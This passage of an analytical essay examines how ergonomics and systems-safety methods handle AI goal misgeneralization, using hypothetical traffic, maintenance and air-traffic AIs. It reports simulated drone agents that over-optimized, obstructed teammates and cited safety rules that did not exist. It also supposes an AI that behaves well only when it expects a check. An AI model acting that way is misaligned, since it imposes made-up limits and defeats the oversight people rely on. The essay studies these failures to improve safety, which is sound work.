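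Fourth, the diagrams don't measure how hard the system optimizes. If the city replaced the AI with a timer that alternated between two old plans, most of the boxes and arrows would stay the same, but the danger would change. A controller that is allowed to add at most 10 seconds to a 30-second wait can never reach D's 180 seconds, even if it has learned to ignore pedestrians, whereas one that searches every possible timetable may find plans worse than D. The scores EAST analysts calculate measure how well connected an agent is, which has little to do with how widely it searches.

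An STPA analyst could describe the search in words as part of the AI's control algorithm, but STPA has no scale for measuring it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers partial measures by testing language model agents in small grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time when it had to collect a key to open a door on the way to its goal. It was also drawn towards objects that looked like goals but were useless for the task. Such tests show how reliably an agent pursues a goal and what distracts it, but they don't predict how far a traffic AI would go to save drivers another second.

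### Shared strengths

The formal accounts of goal misgeneralization describe a set of training situations and a new situation, but leave out the people involved between the two. All four methods let an analyst include these people, though the abstraction hierarchy shows only their functions. For an organization that wants to prevent the failure, including them may be as useful as knowing exactly what the AI learned.

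Somebody chose the training districts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a training situation "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal there only at a cost to the right one, or at least might do so. If α is the share of distinguishing situations and ε is the shortfall from a perfect score that training tolerates, with scores running from 0 to 1, the paper proves that a wrong goal can survive whenever

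α ≤ ε.

In the traffic example, the penalty can be very small. If one training district in a hundred had been like the new one, an AI that chose D there would have lost 115 points in that district, or 1.15 points on average across all districts. The best possible average cost was 90.4, so developers who stopped training at about 1.3% above that could have accepted the AI and thought it nearly perfect.

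The theorem takes α as given, but in a city α results from decisions that an analyst can trace. The developer may have picked districts with modern sensors, which may have been installed first in the compact centre, where short signal cycles suit everybody. A council may have refused to take part. An AcciMap can show these reasons, and an STPA analyst can ask who had the authority to add a different kind of district. The person who knew about the school across the main road probably worked for the city, not the developer.

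Somebody also approved the extension to the new district. Salmon and colleagues used an earlier diagram of who controls the Queensland road system to set the boundary of their hierarchy. That diagram runs from international bodies and parliament through government agencies and local managers to the street. A diagram that broad helps an analyst find the office that could have refused or delayed permission, or asked for a trial first. It also shows whether that office knew anything about the training. If the office based its approval on crash records and vehicle delay, it would have been informed about only two of the three things the city cared about.

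Finally, people who know nothing about AI could have noticed the failure. A parent, a crossing guard or a bus driver would have seen the crowd at the kerb on the first morning. The control room would have had more trouble noticing it, because D's figures for crashes and vehicle delay are both better than C's. In the scores that McLean and colleagues published for their road manager, pedestrians send information to 20 of the other 32 agents. An analyst can use such a network to work out which of those agents would pass on a complaint, and to whom.

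## Proposed extensions and the dispute over their value

Ergonomists recognized early that AI would challenge their methods. Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021), in *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, considered how fifteen categories of method could help people design "Prometheus", physicist Max Tegmark's imaginary artificial general intelligence. They concluded that every category could contribute but that certain methods needed extending. This assessment is generous, and it comes from people who work in the discipline. Like the aircraft and road manager studies, it also depends on a system that nobody can test.

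McLean, who led the road manager study, objects that most of the methods produce a static picture and that those covering whole organizations take a long time to apply, whereas an advanced AI might learn and change quickly. McLean also doubts that a hierarchy of controllers, as in STAMP, will describe future systems that work more like networks. One proposed remedy is to combine the diagrams with computer simulations in which many actors follow their own rules and the analyst observes the results. Hancock is more pessimistic, arguing that companies adopt human-centred design when it pays and that professional standards take so long to write that AI will probably outpace them.

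These complaints are mostly about speed and form. Even if an analyst could redraw a diagram every hour, it might still have only one box for the AI's goal.

### Disagreements among ergonomists

Ergonomists also disagree about which danger the methods should address. Chris Baber, of the University of Birmingham, thinks that alignment, the attempt to make an AI's values match people's, cannot remove the risk. Alignment usually assumes that designers can express human values as quantities to maximize. If they add a number for a value they had neglected, the AI may find a way around it, and they will need another. Baber would rather people discussed the consequences of particular actions in context, and suggests using the values level of the abstraction hierarchy to record what matters in a given field.

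This is a serious objection to the way people specify goals, but goal misgeneralization can happen even when the goal is specified correctly. The reward in CoinRun was correct, and the agent still learned to run to the right. Baber's alternative could also misgeneralize, because an AI that learned from a limited set of discussions about consequences could draw a lesson that fit all of them but failed in a new case.

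McLean raises the concern from the road manager study that an AI might discard some of its programmed goals when they conflict. This resembles the traffic example, where drivers' and pedestrians' interests first conflicted after training had ended. McLean suggests limiting the priority of each programmed goal, but those limits would not necessarily carry over into what the AI learns.

Cooke doubts that general AI is possible and would prefer narrow systems that each do one job well, as one dog sniffs for drugs and another for bombs. Cummings is more concerned about people who trust existing systems too much, such as Tesla owners who climb into the back seat while the car drives. They expressed these views in 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Even then, narrowness offered little protection against goal misgeneralization, since the CoinRun agent could do only one thing and still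 learned the wrong goal. Overtrust makes the problem worse, because repeated success gives people good reason to trust a system until its setting changes.

### Responsibility for what an AI changes

Cognitive work analysis is a family of methods that includes the abstraction hierarchy. *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems* (Baber, Salmon and Waterson, 2026) uses it to work out who should be held responsible for the results of an AI's activity, on the principle that the AI itself cannot be held responsible.

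They first locate the AI in the hierarchy. An ordinary tool belongs at the bottom, among the physical objects, and its user decides what it is for. In their case study, which includes scheduling road maintenance, the AI works higher up, at the level of functions, and so influences the system's values. Introducing it therefore means redesigning people's work. Traffic managers might have to take on maintenance scheduling, or highway engineers might need a new role confirming the AI's schedule. Either change would also require more coordination with everyone else.

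Suppose the busiest roads in every training district were also the most worn, and the AI learned to repair busy roads instead of worn ones. In a new district, it postpones work on a quiet lane with a failing bridge. An engineer who knows about the bridge can refuse to confirm the schedule, even though all the equipment works. The method therefore helps with harm that occurs without a breakdown. It also helps with unstated values, because somebody is responsible for each value that the AI affects. It does little to distinguish the goal the AI was given from the one it learned. The engineer can tell that the schedule is bad, but not whether the developers should correct the reward or the training districts.

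The new role could also fail as Uber's did. An engineer who confirms hundreds of sensible entries a week may stop reading them. Baber and colleagues say that human oversight must give people meaningful control of the AI. In this case, the engineer would need time to check the schedule, authority to reject it and information about the roads.

### Failure modes of human-machine teams

Designers can change a system more cheaply before they build it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to examine at that stage how people and AI might fail together. "Left shifting" means moving tests towards the start of a project.

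The analyst first draws the activities of the person and the machine in parallel lanes. Each follows a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the two loops may run at very different speeds. The analyst marks every point where one loop passes something to the other, applies a general list of failures to each point, and adapts those failures to the application. Finally, the analyst traces the causes and effects of each failure.

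Larwood and colleagues use the example of a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. They based it on a December 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency. In one possible failure, the AI makes a recommendation that the controller cannot understand in time. If this happens repeatedly, the controller might ignore the AI altogether, which they classify as disuse, or accept its advice without understanding it, which they classify as misuse. Possible causes include unfamiliar data, or an AI whose output changes a lot when its input changes slightly.

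They also give six questions about the machine's behaviour. The last column applies these to a hypothetical case to see how well they would expose a wrongly learned goal. In this case, the reward correctly puts emergencies first, but in every training emergency the aircraft in trouble was also the nearest to the runway, and the AI has learned to land the nearest aircraft first.

| Property | What the analyst asks | What the landing AI would show |
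|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response? | Very likely, unless the tests include emergencies farther away |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable responses have a pattern? | Yes; each puts a nearer aircraft ahead of an emergency |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same response? | Yes |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output much? | Rarely |
| Uncertainty | Does the AI handle and report confidence properly? | It may report high confidence in a bad sequence |
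| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the limits of the design? | No; the sequence is wrong but looks as competent as ever |

The question about bias comes closest, because the pattern in the errors is a clue to the learned goal. But the analyst needs several errors to compare, and here the first could be fatal. Larwood and colleagues suggest a warning when the AI reaches the edge of its intended operating conditions, though they concede that this edge can be hard to detect. The warning might not trigger in this case, because emergencies and distant aircraft were each familiar and only their combination was new.

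Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that the operator's intent and the machine's goals can conflict, and they would welcome further sets of questions. A useful addition would be "What other goal would explain all the good responses?" Their method currently helps mainly with harm that occurs without a breakdown, as when a controller misuses or neglects an AI that is working normally. Unstated values enter the analysis only through what the designers consider acceptable.

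### Watching over-optimization in a simulated team

A simulation lets an analyst observe behaviour they would otherwise have to imagine. Volkova's *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* describes a simulated drone mission with three AI agents. A Pilot flies, a Navigator manages the constraints and a Photographer tries to take the required pictures. Volkova changes one factor at a time, such as the agents' autonomy, the human operator's expertise or the fuel level. A log records every event, and the analysis scores each session on ten categories of risk, weighted by severity.

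Some agents disregarded the Navigator's constraints and chose efficient but unsafe routes, which Volkova calls over-optimization. Others followed the agreed route but positioned themselves so that a teammate could not do its job, sometimes citing safety rules that did not exist. Nobody had programmed the agents to be hostile, but the design gave each one objectives that could conflict with the team's, so their behavior may have come from those objectives rather than from anything they had learned.

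The numerical results are preliminary, and only three of 22 comparisons were statistically significant. Volkova reports that the fuel level reduced the risk of missing an anomaly by 160.7% but increased the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7%. A risk cannot fall by more than 100% of its starting value, so the 160.7% must be a percentage of something else. The third significant effect was an 8.0% reduction in inadequate supervision, linked to the state of communications. Volkova concludes that no factor protects against every risk. The fuel result supports this, but the similar reversals reported for autonomy, safety alignment and operator expertise are weaker evidence because those comparisons were not among the three significant ones.

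The simulation helps most with harm that occurs without a breakdown. A broken-links analysis would have counted the agent that followed the route and thwarted its teammate as a success, because the instruction arrived and the agent obeyed it. The simulation log also helps with unstated values, since an analyst who later thinks of a neglected value can score the old sessions for it. However, the log can only contain harm that the simulation can represent, so it cannot show a drone endangering a village that is missing from the simulated landscape.

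The CoinRun researchers also found the learned goal by changing one factor at a time, so the testbed could be used to find learned goals too. Volkova would have to choose changes that distinguish between particular goals, for example by offering the Pilot a shortcut that was never available in training. This will matter more if the project goes ahead with its plan to train the agents on examples instead of having them look up written doctrine.

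### The argument from old disasters

All of these extensions treat AI as the kind of hazard that ergonomists already study. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) defend that assumption at length in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, the area under a curve, is a common measure of a model's performance, and the title refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which turned attention from reckless drivers to the design of cars. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety for it. They identify six lessons from earlier disasters that AI companies have not learned.

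| Lesson | An earlier disaster | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk | NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range for *Challenger* | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives work against safety | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release |
| Permanent haste uses up safety margins | The US Navy cut short an overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion*, which was later lost | Companies release trial versions that others come to depend on |
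| Bad news does not travel | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a stress test gave a worrying result | Managers sideline research on harms |
| Safe parts do not make a safe system | Chernobyl's operators told investigators that they had followed procedure | Companies rely on filters and guard models |
| Designers pass responsibility down | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame |

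The Boeing case is the closest to goal misgeneralization. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways. Fatal accidents followed. Developers make a similar mistake when they treat a model's good behaviour in training as evidence of how it will behave in a new setting. The similarity ends there, because Boeing's subsystem had not learned a goal and an engineer could have compared the two designs on paper.

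The last row of the table is relevant to any plan to add human oversight. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could not really control. Prosecutors charged Uber's operator with negligent homicide. The highway engineer who confirms an AI's maintenance schedule could be blamed in the same way.

A broader version of the argument is that controls on AI must extend throughout society. Society designed its laws, fines, social conventions and physical barriers for people, who dislike prison and disapproval. An AI may not respond to such deterrents, so institutions would need additional controls that suit AI. Road safety is a possible model. It combines driver training, licensing, road design and vehicle standards, so no single measure has to be perfect.

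That is a good reason not to rely on one barrier, but it leaves open which controls to add and who should add them first. It is also in tension with the argument from old disasters. Kroll and colleagues want companies to use existing safety science because AI is not exceptional, whereas the case for a new layer of controls depends on AI being unlike the people the old controls restrain.

### The objection that the diagram relocates the problem

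A machine learning researcher could accept all six lessons and still find the explanation incomplete. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because the coin was always at the end of the level, not because of a sales target or a manager who disliked bad news. A better safety culture would have helped only if it had led someone to move the coin. On this view, a sociotechnical diagram locates the problem in the organization rather than the network, but doesn't explain why the network learned the wrong goal.

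Chance strengthens the objection. When two training runs in the same organization produce different goals, nothing about the organization can explain the difference.

The choice of cases is another difficulty. Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and looked for organizational faults, and they also say that such faults are widespread in information technology. An engineer cannot use a fault that most companies share to identify which of ten systems has learned the wrong goal. To show that such faults make accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare these cases with companies that had the same faults but no disaster. The reliability studies of AcciMap also found that analysts disagree considerably when they map the same accident.

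Kroll and colleagues treat alignment, like robustness and benchmark performance, as a property of components. They consider such properties necessary but not sufficient for safety, and they are right that a well-behaved model can do harm in a badly run organization. But good management is not sufficient either, because a model can have a wrong goal that nobody has detected. They come close to conceding this when they ask whether STAMP needs to change for AI systems, which are "often specified inductively rather than procedurally", meaning that the system learns what to do from examples instead of following written steps. They leave the question open, and goal misgeneralization is one of the failures that make it hard to answer.

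### Different questions and different remedies

One reply is that the two explanations answer different questions. The landing AI makes this easier to see.

| Question | Possible explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the AI learn to land the nearest aircraft first? | In every training emergency, the aircraft in trouble was the nearest | Train it on emergencies farther from the runway |
| Why did the airport start using it? | Managers accepted a high accuracy score, and no one could demand another test | Give a safety reviewer the power to delay its introduction |
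| Why did it stay in use after its first bad recommendation? | The controller overruled it and had no reason to report it | Collect and review near misses |

New training examples would correct this AI, but the airport would approve the next one just as carelessly. A stronger reviewer might catch a flaw in the next AI, but would not change what this one has learned.

Another reply is that the technical cause itself results from people's decisions, as with the choice of training districts in the traffic example. At an airport, the training emergencies might be too alike because they came from the runway with the best records, or because the contract did not cover simulating rare ones.

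Moving the problem to the organization can also be useful in itself, because people there may be able to act without knowing what the AI has learned. The airport could require its software to put every declared emergency first, whatever the AI recommends. Somebody has to think of the rule, though, and ergonomics methods can widen the search, as when McLean and colleagues found risks beyond their road manager's stated goals.

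The two sides also differ about how capable AI will become. Kroll and colleagues refuse to treat AI as a disaster in itself and want to focus on how its parts interact in real systems. Salmon uses many of the same methods but fears that an advanced AI could be catastrophic even while doing what its designers built it to do. Organizational controls may be enough to contain a wrongly learned goal if the AI remains a component that people can inspect and switch off, but they become much less dependable if the AI can predict the checks and behave well only when it expects one.

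An organization can set some limits in advance. Kroll and colleagues describe the "error budget" that large internet companies use. A company might decide that a service must be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. Once the service has used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features, and managers who want to overrule them have to justify it. A city could similarly budget for long waits at its crossings and stop extending the traffic AI once the waits exceeded the budget. But the city would have to measure the waits, whereas an internet company soon hears that its service is down.

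People can also look for rival goals before an accident. In a premortem, which Kroll and colleagues recommend, a team imagines that its project has already failed and suggests reasons. The airport's team could imagine that the AI had skilfully landed aircraft in a dangerous order, and ask what goal it might have been pursuing. A controller might suggest "land the nearest first", and an engineer could then test for that goal in a simulator. Kroll and colleagues warn that appointed critics have little effect when the rest of the team treats the criticism as an exercise. The airport would therefore have to agree beforehand to delay the launch until somebody has tested for any plausible rival goal.
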